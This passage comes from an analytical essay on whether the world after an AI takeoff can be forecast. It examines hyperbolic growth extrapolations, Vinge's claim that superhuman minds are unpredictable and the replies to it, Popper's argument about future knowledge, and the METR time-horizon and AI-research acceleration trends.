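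World output since he wrote has also grown more slowly than his preferred fit predicted. With the values in the table, it should have grown by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, but according to Roodman it doubled. This makes the 6.3-year doubling time doubtful, and the forecast of weeks is based on that figure. If the actual 19 years is used instead, the same method gives a next doubling time of between four weeks and five months.

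Forecasts of the date have been worse. Hanson tested his method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The fit gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but moved the date when industry became dominant from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that the method was less reliable about timing than about growth rates, though the 6.4-year figure was also still untested. Forecasts from hyperbolic curves have a similar problem with timing.

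| Data behind the curve | Date of infinite growth |
|---|---|
| World population over 2,000 years (von Foerster and colleagues) | 2026 |
| World output over two million years (Hanson's best hyperbola) | 2004 |
| World output since 10,000 BC (Roodman) | 2047, give or take 16 years |

Roodman's date is early partly because his model predicts faster growth for an economy of 2019's size than actually occurred. If the curve instead starts from the actual doubling between 2000 and 2019, and each later doubling takes two-thirds as long as the last, it reaches infinity around 2060. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes how much the projected date depends on the starting point. Growth in the first five centuries AD pointed to a date between 1700 and 2000, while growth in the next five centuries pointed to about 2100.

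Christiano argued that such accuracy is still useful. Someone in 10,000 BC who wanted to predict when space travel or the cure for a disease would arrive could have come within a few per cent by predicting the date of the Industrial Revolution. But a few per cent of 12,000 years is several centuries, which is too imprecise to help people decide what to do in the next thirty years.

The record does not even establish that growth will speed up again. A commenter on *Hyperbolic growth* noted that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5%, which seemed unprecedented, and suggested that the fastest growth was already in the past. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run patterns in history, interprets the date at which the hyperbola reaches infinity as the point when change starts to slow. Falling birth rates could plausibly explain such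 a slowdown. Whether AI will make up for the resulting loss of workers depends on what AI can do, which we can't learn from data that predates it.

Steady economic growth would also be weak evidence that science had not changed. The economic historian Anton Howes, commenting on Garfinkel's post, explained that even a very large improvement in a small part of the economy has little effect on the total. Farming and manufacturing have improved enormously in recent times, but they are now too small a share of output for this to raise the total much. Research is also a small share, so AI could transform mathematics or chip design years before world output changed noticeably.

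Even if all these objections hold, growth rates have changed by large factors before, and extending the previous few generations' growth would have missed those changes. So 150 years of steady growth is a poor reason for confidence about the next hundred. A government planning for 2100 should take seriously the possibility of growth many times faster than today's, but it has no good reason to put 2047 or a two-week doubling time in its plans.

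## Whether weaker minds can predict stronger ones

If the old trends stop working after a takeoff, a forecaster could still try to work out what the new minds would do. According to Premise 6, this would fail because weaker minds cannot predict stronger ones. The premise supports the unpredictability claim only if it is true of nearly every question worth asking.

### The wall and the goldfish

Vinge first encountered the problem while writing fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" was about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence, and the obvious sequel would have been about the first amplified human. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Yudkowsky's account of how to reason about smarter minds, quotes Vinge's recollection of trying to write something similar. The editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

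By 1993, Vinge thought that other science fiction writers had run into the same difficulty and felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set the unimaginable millions of years in the future, but now even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to the posthuman period. In *Singular Visionary*, a Wired interview that Elon University dates to 1995, he said that what came after machines smarter than any human was "completely unknowable".

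Vinge liked to explain this with Mark Twain and a goldfish. If a time machine brought Twain to the twenty-first century, somebody could explain it to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought people would be in the goldfish's position after the singularity.

The comparison is about understanding, but premise 6 is about prediction. Twain could have understood the twenty-first century without having predicted it, and some creatures predict things they don't understand. Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in a 1998 online discussion of Vinge's idea, gave the example of a butterfly. It treats people as a possible threat and keeps away from them, so it successfully predicts the one thing about people that matters to it. Even if posthumans were as far above people as people are above insects, some predictions might still work. But evolution shaped the butterfly's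 behaviour over millions of years of encounters with large animals, an advantage people would lack.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

The chess argument, as Yudkowsky described it in 2007, is that a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it will move. This is correct, because anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well by making those moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one wherever perfect play is out of reach. The rule doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because anyone can learn to play it perfectly and a superintelligence could do no better.

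But people who cannot predict a strong player's moves can often predict the result. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined world champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so he would have guessed the same move for either of them in any position, but he still expected Kasparov to win. Predicting the whole game would be far harder, since even someone who guessed each move correctly half the time would get all the moves in a 40-move game right only about once in a trillion games.

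*Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary chess player, RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a spectator, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The spectator's forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while a strange move by Deep Blue probably has an advantage the spectator missed.

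As a player gets stronger, a spectator becomes less sure of its moves but more sure of the result. Yudkowsky called this "Vingean uncertainty", and the article explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

A different objection, from a reader of *Vinge's Principle*, is that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by carrying out the program's calculations on paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, a person would need nearly 70,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its computation. A second computer running the same program could do it in three minutes. The rule is therefore about what a weaker mind can predict with the time and tools it has.

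Running a copy of an AI is of little use for predicting its research, because predicting a discovery in full is the same as making it. If a company ran a copy of an AI mathematician to find out what the original would prove next week, the company would then have the proof.

### What the forecaster has to know

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. To predict this, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough to follow it.

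Forecasts about research also require that the goal be achievable. The airport example meets this condition because the airport exists. A superhuman mathematician asked in 2025 to prove the Exponential Time Hypothesis could not have done so, however intelligent, because the hypothesis is false. Similarly, knowing that powerful minds want to cure a disease makes a cure much more likely only if a cure is possible.

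The condition about goals is usually the harder one to meet. Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal, and the rules of chess define what counts as winning. Nobody has a comparable statement of what a language model will pursue when it has more freedom than it had in training. Forecasters can avoid this problem as long as people set the research problems, because the goal is then to solve the assigned problem. So this kind of prediction works best while humans still choose the direction of science, and it is least reliable if premise 3 is true.

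Even then, a forecaster may be able to predict some of what a stronger mind will do. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of people finding a huge alien machine whose purpose they cannot guess. If it contained superconducting cables, they could infer that its builders wanted to move electrical power efficiently. Minds with very different aims may need the same means, an idea known as instrumental convergence. On this reasoning, posthuman researchers would probably improve their energy supply and their computers, whatever their goals. The forecast would fail for a mind that already had all the power its goal required, and it does not indicate how much effort would go into anything else.

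### A very strong claim

The fullest debate on these questions took place in 1998. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, as he explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and a two-week open discussion followed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people were using "singularity" for three separate claims: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would exist, and that nobody could predict what came afterwards. He thought the first two might well be true without the third. He considered unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that knowledge of the later world is impossible, not just that people have little of it now. Anyone who accepted it would also have no reason to try to make the singularity turn out well, since they could not foresee the effects of their actions.

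Vinge's own essay does not go that far. He compared the singularity to an avalanche and wrote that people are free to set the initial conditions so that events turn out less badly. He admitted that the right nudge might not be clear, but choosing any nudge requires some idea of where it will lead.

Bostrom suggested economic reasoning as one of two ways of making predictions. If several independent minds were competing, it should predict some of their behaviour. For example, rival posthuman laboratories would presumably use fewer chips for a given job if chips became more expensive. However, he suspected that there might be only one such mind, in which case this reasoning would not apply.

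Bostrom also suggested starting from values. People will build the first superintelligence and can influence what it wants, and it will have the power to make the world fit its wishes. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time, work out which state of the world would contain the most of each valued thing, and predict that the world will settle into one of those states. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis" and accepted that it might leave out a great deal. Someone who knew that a mind wanted to maximise pleasure might still be unable to calculate what physical structure would do so, or to imagine living in the resulting world.

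The method depends on the builders passing on their values. Bostrom assumed that only a serious mistake would prevent this, which has become harder to believe since people began trying to train such systems. The method also works best for a mind that wants as much as possible of one thing. Most people want many things that conflict, and a machine that shared all those wants would not have a single end state to calculate.

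Anders Sandberg, quoted by another commentator, worried that people who say nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity are "ending all further inquiry", much as believers do when they call something the will of God. Hanson added that many of Vinge's fans rebuked others for even attempting such analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans in return. The claim could still be true, since true claims can also discourage research. But it needs a good argument behind it, because people who believe it will stop looking for evidence against it.

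Vinge said he liked to speculate about superhumans despite his intuition that they were unknowable, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the takeoff was soft.

### Whether the gap is one of degree or kind

Hanson argued that the goldfish comparison wrongly assumes that creatures stand on a single scale of intelligence and that none can understand another much higher up. He thought a creature's ability to understand other minds depends on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. A goldfish can't understand people because it seems incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have general language, which can express a very wide range of ideas, so they can understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own.

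Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, made a similar point by comparing machines. A computer with a large memory can do much more than one with a small memory, but they differ only in degree, whereas any computer differs in kind from a wristwatch. Sullivan saw no evidence that anything stands above people as a computer stands above a watch, and he thought an open-minded person with enough time and data could understand whatever a superior mind did.

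"Enough time" assumes a lot, but Hanson answered that people already get round their individual limits by working in groups, which can understand and manage things that no single member could. Still, some decisions may have no short explanation. Deep Blue may choose a move by comparing billions of positions, and a person who knows exactly how the program searches may be unable to explain the move except by saying that it scored highest. Hanson is probably right that people could learn how a posthuman mind works in general, but they may not be able to follow its reasons in a particular case.

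Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, but his intuition still favoured the strong claim, partly because of how he expected superhuman minds to be organised. In distributed computer systems, processes constantly start, stop and combine. In *Singularity*, a message to the online discussion, he wrote that if some of those processes had human ability or more, strange things would happen to the idea of a lasting self. This is a better objection to Bostrom's economics than to Hanson's point about abstraction, because economists usually assume agents who stay the same long enough to have stable preferences. If minds can merge and split, it is unclear whose preferences count.

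However, in a 1996 essay that he attached to his replies, Vinge compared such minds to corporations, which also merge and break up while most of their knowledge survives. Economists can still often predict how companies will respond to a tax or a shortage. The comparison suggests that a posthuman world could be strange to live in and still be partly predictable.

Vinge had also become more sympathetic to views like Hanson's over the previous five or ten years. Self-awareness is probably a small part of what goes on in a human mind, and the same might be true of a superhuman one. Such a being might resemble a person with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'", whose conscious decisions drew on enormous amounts of unconscious work. People could imagine such a being fairly easily, although it might be no better at explaining its hunches to them than they are at explaining theirs to one another.

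The two sides ended up closer than they began. Early in the online discussion, in another message headed *Singularity*, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that it was hard to object to the milder "qualitatively less understandable". They still disagreed about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that they can hardly imagine what their descendants will be like in a billion years, but Vinge thought a change of that size might happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI. He also did not give up the stronger wording. After retiring from teaching, he told the interviewer Blaschke that the later world was "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity".

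### Limits that apply to any mind

The physicist Michael Nielsen set a much lower standard for prediction than Vinge's word "unknowable" implies. He considered an event predictable to some extent whenever there is reason to think one outcome more likely than another. For example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would win the 1996 US presidential election, but the evidence beforehand made it very likely. By that standard, Nielsen found it "ridiculous" to say that people could make no useful predictions about a world that AI dominates.

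He proposed starting by ruling out things that no mind could do. If special relativity is right, a faster-than-light signal could also be sent into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible for any mind to send. No algorithm can classify all topological spaces. Such limits can sometimes be found without new physics. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s.

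Vinge once suggested that after the singularity any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success. He later agreed that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are not attainable.

Since then, computer science has shown why it matters whether a limit has been proved. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was only a conjecture, and a forecaster who had put "no mind will solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time" on a list like Nielsen's would have had to cross it out in October 2026. A theorem cannot be overturned in this way. Physical laws fall between the two, because the mathematics may be correct while the theory turns out to be wrong in conditions nobody has tested.

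Even experts can confuse a proved limit with an assumed one. Nielsen's main example from computing was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a very large logic circuit given only a short description of it. He wrote that it had been proved impossible to solve efficiently on either a classical or a quantum computer. Theorists had proved this for classical computers that follow fixed steps, but in 1998 the quantum claim was still an assumption.

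A proved limit may also matter less than it seems. Such proofs usually show that no method works quickly on every possible input, but an AI might only need to solve the inputs that come up in practice. The reverse happened with 3-SAT, where the theoretical limit fell but the new algorithm is too slow for practical use. Someone who had predicted only that no program would soon solve every large 3-SAT problem quickly would still be right.

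Nielsen conceded that limits like these are not the most interesting things to know about the future. He was unsure whether anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even without AI.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Long before Vinge's essay, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of science, even when only humans are doing it. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history so far as it depends on new knowledge.

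The argument depends mainly on its second step. If knowledge really grows, Popper wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who predicted the content of special relativity in 1900 would already have had the theory, so it would no longer have been a future discovery. Popper held that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, and that the same is true of a whole society of predictors.

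Popper's argument resembles the chess argument, with theories in place of moves, but it does not depend on any difference in intelligence. It applies to human scientists predicting other human scientists, and to posthumans predicting themselves. If it made forecasting hopeless after a takeoff, forecasting would already have been hopeless before it.

Popper's argument that we cannot predict future knowledge still leaves room for some forecasts. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict several undiscovered elements and their properties, and chemists found one of them, gallium, four years later. He could do this because the prediction followed from a theory he already had. He could not have predicted quantum mechanics, which later explained the table's structure. Popper also accepted that economists and others can predict what will happen under stated conditions. Forecasters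 of computer chips did well for decades without knowing which inventions would keep the trend going.

A takeoff would make Popper's problem worse in at least two ways. New ideas would arrive faster, so forecasts would go out of date sooner. If research moved a hundred times faster, a forecast that would now hold for ten years might hold for about five weeks. Forecasters would also lose a source of information. They can now ask scientists which experiments look promising and understand the answers, but they might not understand a posthuman's half-finished ideas or have any access to them.

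Both of these are differences of degree. The message *Re: The Singularity* points out that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 did no better with 1998. It suggests that Vinge was worried instead about people being unable even to imagine the possibilities. That would be closer to a difference in kind, especially if people could not understand the discoveries even afterward. Human science has never had that problem for long, because scientists can learn what others have found.

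The only good test so far supports Hanson's view. When Anthropic released its 3-SAT algorithm, humans understood only parts of the paper, but researchers were posting simpler proofs within days. But the systems that found the result may not be far above the best human mathematicians, so this is weak evidence about minds as far above ours as ours are above chimpanzees'.

People could also ask the stronger minds for forecasts. Popper's argument does not rule out a machine predicting what human scientists will discover, and the machine might be very good at predicting elections or the weather. But the argument does apply to the machine's predictions of its own future discoveries, and people would need some reason to trust its answers.

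Premise 6 is therefore true of the content of particular discoveries, but there it adds little to what Popper had already said about human science. It is false of many other things a planner would want to know, though some of these could be forecast only very roughly.

| What someone might want to predict | Level of detail available | What the forecast depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Results that a mathematical proof rules out | Certain | The proof covers the case in question |
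| Results that well-tested physics rules out, such as signals faster than light | Nearly certain | The theory holds in untested conditions |
| The winner of a contest between very unequal minds | The result, but not the moves | Both minds' goals are known |
| Whether researchers will reach a stated goal | A rough probability, with no account of the method | The goal is possible and the researchers pursue it |
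| How competing laboratories respond to prices or shortages | The direction, and sometimes the approximate size | Several independent minds compete |
| What kinds of technology posthumans will improve | Broad categories, such as energy and computing | Their goals still require more of them |
| How fast science will advance | A wide range, with minimum times where experiments cannot be hurried | Estimates of research effort and its returns |
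| The content of a new theory | Almost none, beyond what existing theories imply | |
| Institutions and daily life among posthumans | Almost none | |

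## How forecasts based on human trends have fared so far

No takeoff has happened, so nobody can directly check whether human trends would hold after one. But AI has been taking over parts of research since about 2025, and forecasters have published predictions throughout. If human trends become less useful for forecasting as AI replaces human researchers, those predictions should have done worst where AI contributes most, and trends that people still control should have continued much as before.

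| Trend | Who produces it | What a break would look like |
|---|---|---|
| What AI systems can do | Researchers at AI companies, increasingly with help from AI | A lasting change of pace that extra staff and computing power cannot explain |
| Research staff, chips and spending | Managers, investors and manufacturers | Progress that stops following these inputs |
| Adoption and law | Customers, employers, officials and voters | Businesses adopting AI, or governments regulating it, much faster than earlier technologies |

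### How METR measures AI ability

Forecasters' favourite measure of AI ability is METR's time horizon, the length, in human working time, of the tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR gives the same tasks to AI systems and to skilled professionals, and treats the time a person needs as a measure of difficulty. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each AI makes six attempts at every task, and METR then fits a curve that links its chance of success to the human time, $t$:

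$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when $t$ equals $h$. The exponent $b$ describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. If an AI has a horizon of two hours and $b$ is 1, it should complete 20% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks, which makes its 80% horizon 30 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. An AI with that horizon can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people METR timed had little background in them, like new hires. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon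 of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third and always failed another third.

### A trend that sped up

METR's first estimates, published in March 2025, showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found faster growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

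By the end of 2025, the original trend already underestimated progress substantially. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour in February of that year. A seven-month doubling time implied about 2.4 hours nine months later, but Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours (confidence interval 2.8 to 12 hours). The forecast correctly predicted exponential growth, but its estimate was too low by a factor of two.

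Part of the change came from the tasks. For models since 2023, METR's old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, and the new ones gave 131. The new tasks lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the measured growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 faster. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, only five have times measured from people doing them, and the rest have estimated times.

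The scale used to measure time horizons may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and the leading models passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so some of the fast doubling in those years may reflect the uneven scale. The unevenness can't explain the growth from one hour to five during 2025, because the models were already past the range where difficulty barely changes.

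Other errors affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. Some of these changes moved the horizons a lot, but none moved the doubling time by more than 10%. An error that makes every horizon twice as long does not change the doubling time. A more worrying bias, which ErnestScribbler could not test, would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the newest models' horizons would be underestimated.

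The acceleration started too early for AI systems doing research to have caused much of it. Anthropic estimates that AI still led less than 1% of its research in February 2026. A more likely cause is that companies greatly increased their spending on reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the January update, gives this as a reason to expect a slower pace again in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If that explanation is right, the original trend sped up while people were still doing nearly all the research, and a forecaster who saw only the trend might have wrongly attributed the change to AI systems doing research.

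It also leaves forecasters with three doubling times to choose from. The table projects each one forward from METR's February 2026 estimate of roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, taking a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Doubling time | Models used | Horizon reaches a working month | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | February 2028 | January 2030 |
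| 131 days | Since 2023 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | January 2027 | November 2027 |

All three extrapolate a human trend, but they disagree by more than two years about when AI will be able to complete tasks that take a person a working year. Chan and colleagues mention a tentative extrapolation in which AI can, by mid-2028, complete AI research projects that last months. If "months" means about three months, that date fits a doubling time between 131 and 196 days.

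### What forecasters expected

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra described a forecast for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Early that year, Opus 4.6 was released with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. From that starting point, even the slowest trend in the table leads to about 38 hours by the end of December, close to Cotra's 80th percentile.

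Nobody can score the forecast properly, because METR ran out of sufficiently difficult tasks first. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. It judged the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement", which is much less precise than an estimate in hours. The model also made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue on an open-ended research task.

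Forecasters who reasoned from causes did not do reliably better. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs, which might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

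In 2026 the error went the other way. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. METR's central estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was about 2 times, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Greenblatt, who was well informed, had taken the possibility of an acceleration seriously a year too early and then underestimated it when it came. This resembles what Armstrong and Collopy's work on causal forces would suggest, since a forecaster can know the direction of the causes without knowing how large the change will be or when it will come.

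In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance of a larger change, in which six years of AI progress would fit into two. The median forecaster with AI expertise gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave it 8%. The change would require three times the old pace, so the doubling at Anthropic falls short, and that doubling is one company's pace over one year. Still, it makes 8% look low, because it is already halfway from the old pace to the threshold.

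Outsiders might not notice such a change while it was happening. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models can still argue that Mythos was a single jump and not a lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear when the chart includes models that Anthropic has used internally but not released. A forecaster using public data could therefore extend an old trend for months after the company's internal models had stopped following it.

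Cotra has tried extrapolating the acceleration itself. If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, a naive calculation reaches superintelligence within a year. But extrapolating a change in pace takes far more data than extrapolating a steady pace, and there has been only one such change, at one company. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, which is another reason for caution.

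### When a benchmark runs out

AI scores on a benchmark can rise sharply with little warning, as they did on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When Tier 4, its hardest part, appeared in July 2025, the best AI scored about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Extending a straight line through those two scores would give an impossible 111% by November.

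A benchmark score cannot go above 100%, so it stops measuring progress just when progress has been fastest. Scores near zero are also hard to interpret, because a model that fails every problem may be close to solving many of them or nowhere near solving any. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argued on these grounds that extrapolation works for tasks AI can already do with some minimal competence, but fails for tasks it does very badly or cannot do at all.

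His evidence is a series of forecasts made before AI did any research. In 2012 Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human ability in 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that it would take a century or more to get there. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers would take over tasks for which programmers could write explicit rules. Deep learning soon made such rules unnecessary. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which included neither programming nor mathematics.

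Erdil's alternative takes $10^{45}$ operations as the most computing that evolution could have used to find the human brain's learning algorithm. He thought that people had spent between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$ operations on their own search by 2025, and that the total would grow about a thousandfold by 2030. If the search is equally likely to succeed at each further power of ten, three powers out of fifteen give a 20% chance of success by then. He halved this to allow for errors in the model, but argued that the true figure should be well above 10% because people can use computing more flexibly than evolution did.

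This forecast hardly depends on how quickly human researchers have solved problems in the past, so it could remain usable if AI or posthuman minds replaced them. But it is vague, since almost anything that happens before 2030 would be compatible with a 10% or 20% chance. No data support its assumption that every power of ten is equally likely. Erdil accepted that extrapolation is often more reliable for abilities that AI already has.

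Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses across the field of artificial general intelligence (AGI) forecasting in their review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND. They define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They note that AI systems often get close to the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years. Too few forecasts have reached their target dates to show whose probabilities are reliable, and few outsiders have tested the influential models that predict progress from computing power.

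Forecasts also depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. One large survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those dates are 69 years apart, although full automation seems to require little more than such machines and time for businesses to adopt them. Describing the same milestone differently moved answers by 10 to 15 years.

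The direction of past revisions may be the most useful evidence in the review. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the date from a survey conducted a year before, and forecasts made by other methods have also moved earlier. Good forecasts should not keep moving in one direction, because anyone who expects next year's estimate to be earlier should move this year's estimate now. Human experts watching mostly human research have been too slow to make that adjustment.

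Sarma and colleagues had GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus write most of their first draft, while people directed the work and checked the facts. They advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and to agree in advance which events would make them reconsider. One event they suggest is AI automating more than half of AI research. In August, Anthropic estimated its own share at 26%.

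### Staff, chips and money

Trends in research inputs have been easier to follow. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. People still decide whom to hire and how many chips to buy. Chip factories take years to build, so much of next year's supply depends on choices already made.

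These trends cannot continue for long, whether or not AI replaces anyone. A company with 5,000 staff that grew 2.5-fold every year would have almost half a million after five years and 48 million after ten. Chips growing 3.3-fold a year would multiply by about 390 in five years, so spending would have to rise 39-fold even if each unit of computing became ten times cheaper. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies already invest more, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Cunningham and colleagues name electricity, capital and economic growth as possible limits.

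A slowdown in chips could slow AI progress even if AI researchers were improving quickly, because algorithms have so far improved alongside increases in computing power. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold a year for the first stage of training to tenfold a year for the whole process. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that the gains increased with model size, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 2.5-fold for the largest.

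The clearest sign of a break so far is in the link between staff and progress. Cotra worked backwards from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic now improve about twice as fast. Better software is only one source of improvement, the other being more computing power for training. If computing kept its old pace, software must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Better software in turn needs both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the labour has sped up, then

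$$\text{speed-up of software progress}=\sqrt{\text{speed-up of labour}}$$

so labour must have sped up by the square of two to three, which is between four and nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff now informally report a 12-fold gain from internal models.

On these figures, each researcher does about ten days of work in a day. A forecast of research effort based on the number of employees, which tends to double or triple in a year, would miss most of the increase. But the square root is an assumption, and a much smaller speed-up would be enough if labour and computing can replace each other more easily than it implies. The calculation's inputs also rest partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

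Spending on chips may not remain a purely human trend either. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue pays for more chips, which lead to better AI, which brings in more revenue. Investors still approve each purchase, but the amount they can approve increasingly depends on what the AI can do.

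Those growth figures could mislead a forecaster, because the sector's total revenue can grow faster each year even if no company speeds up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If OpenAI started with nine times Anthropic's revenue and the two kept growing 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue would grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company would make up more of the total. Whether the sector really accelerates depends on whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it is the larger company.

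### Why AI research could speed up alone

FrontierMath scores and economic statistics give very different impressions of AI progress over the past two years. Both could be accurate if, as Cunningham and colleagues argue, the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms can accelerate even when the broad capabilities useful across the economy do not. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so that feedback loop can speed up even if AI gets no better at work such as running a hospital.

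For broad capabilities to accelerate too, a second quantity matters, which one could call the pass-through. It is the percentage gain in broad capability from algorithms that are 1% more efficient. The condition is

$$\text{feedback within AI research}+\text{change in the pass-through}>1$$

The first term is the percentage rise in the yearly improvement to algorithms when the algorithms are 1% better. If it is above 1, algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. The second term is the percentage change in the pass-through for the same 1% improvement, and it can be negative.

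If the feedback is 1.2 and the pass-through term is −0.4, the sum is 0.8, so broad capabilities fail the condition. After ten doublings of efficiency, algorithms improve four times as fast as at the start. But each gain in efficiency now improves broad capabilities only a sixteenth as much, so they improve at a quarter of their original rate. Progress in AI research would look explosive, while AI would seem to be stagnating in the rest of the economy.

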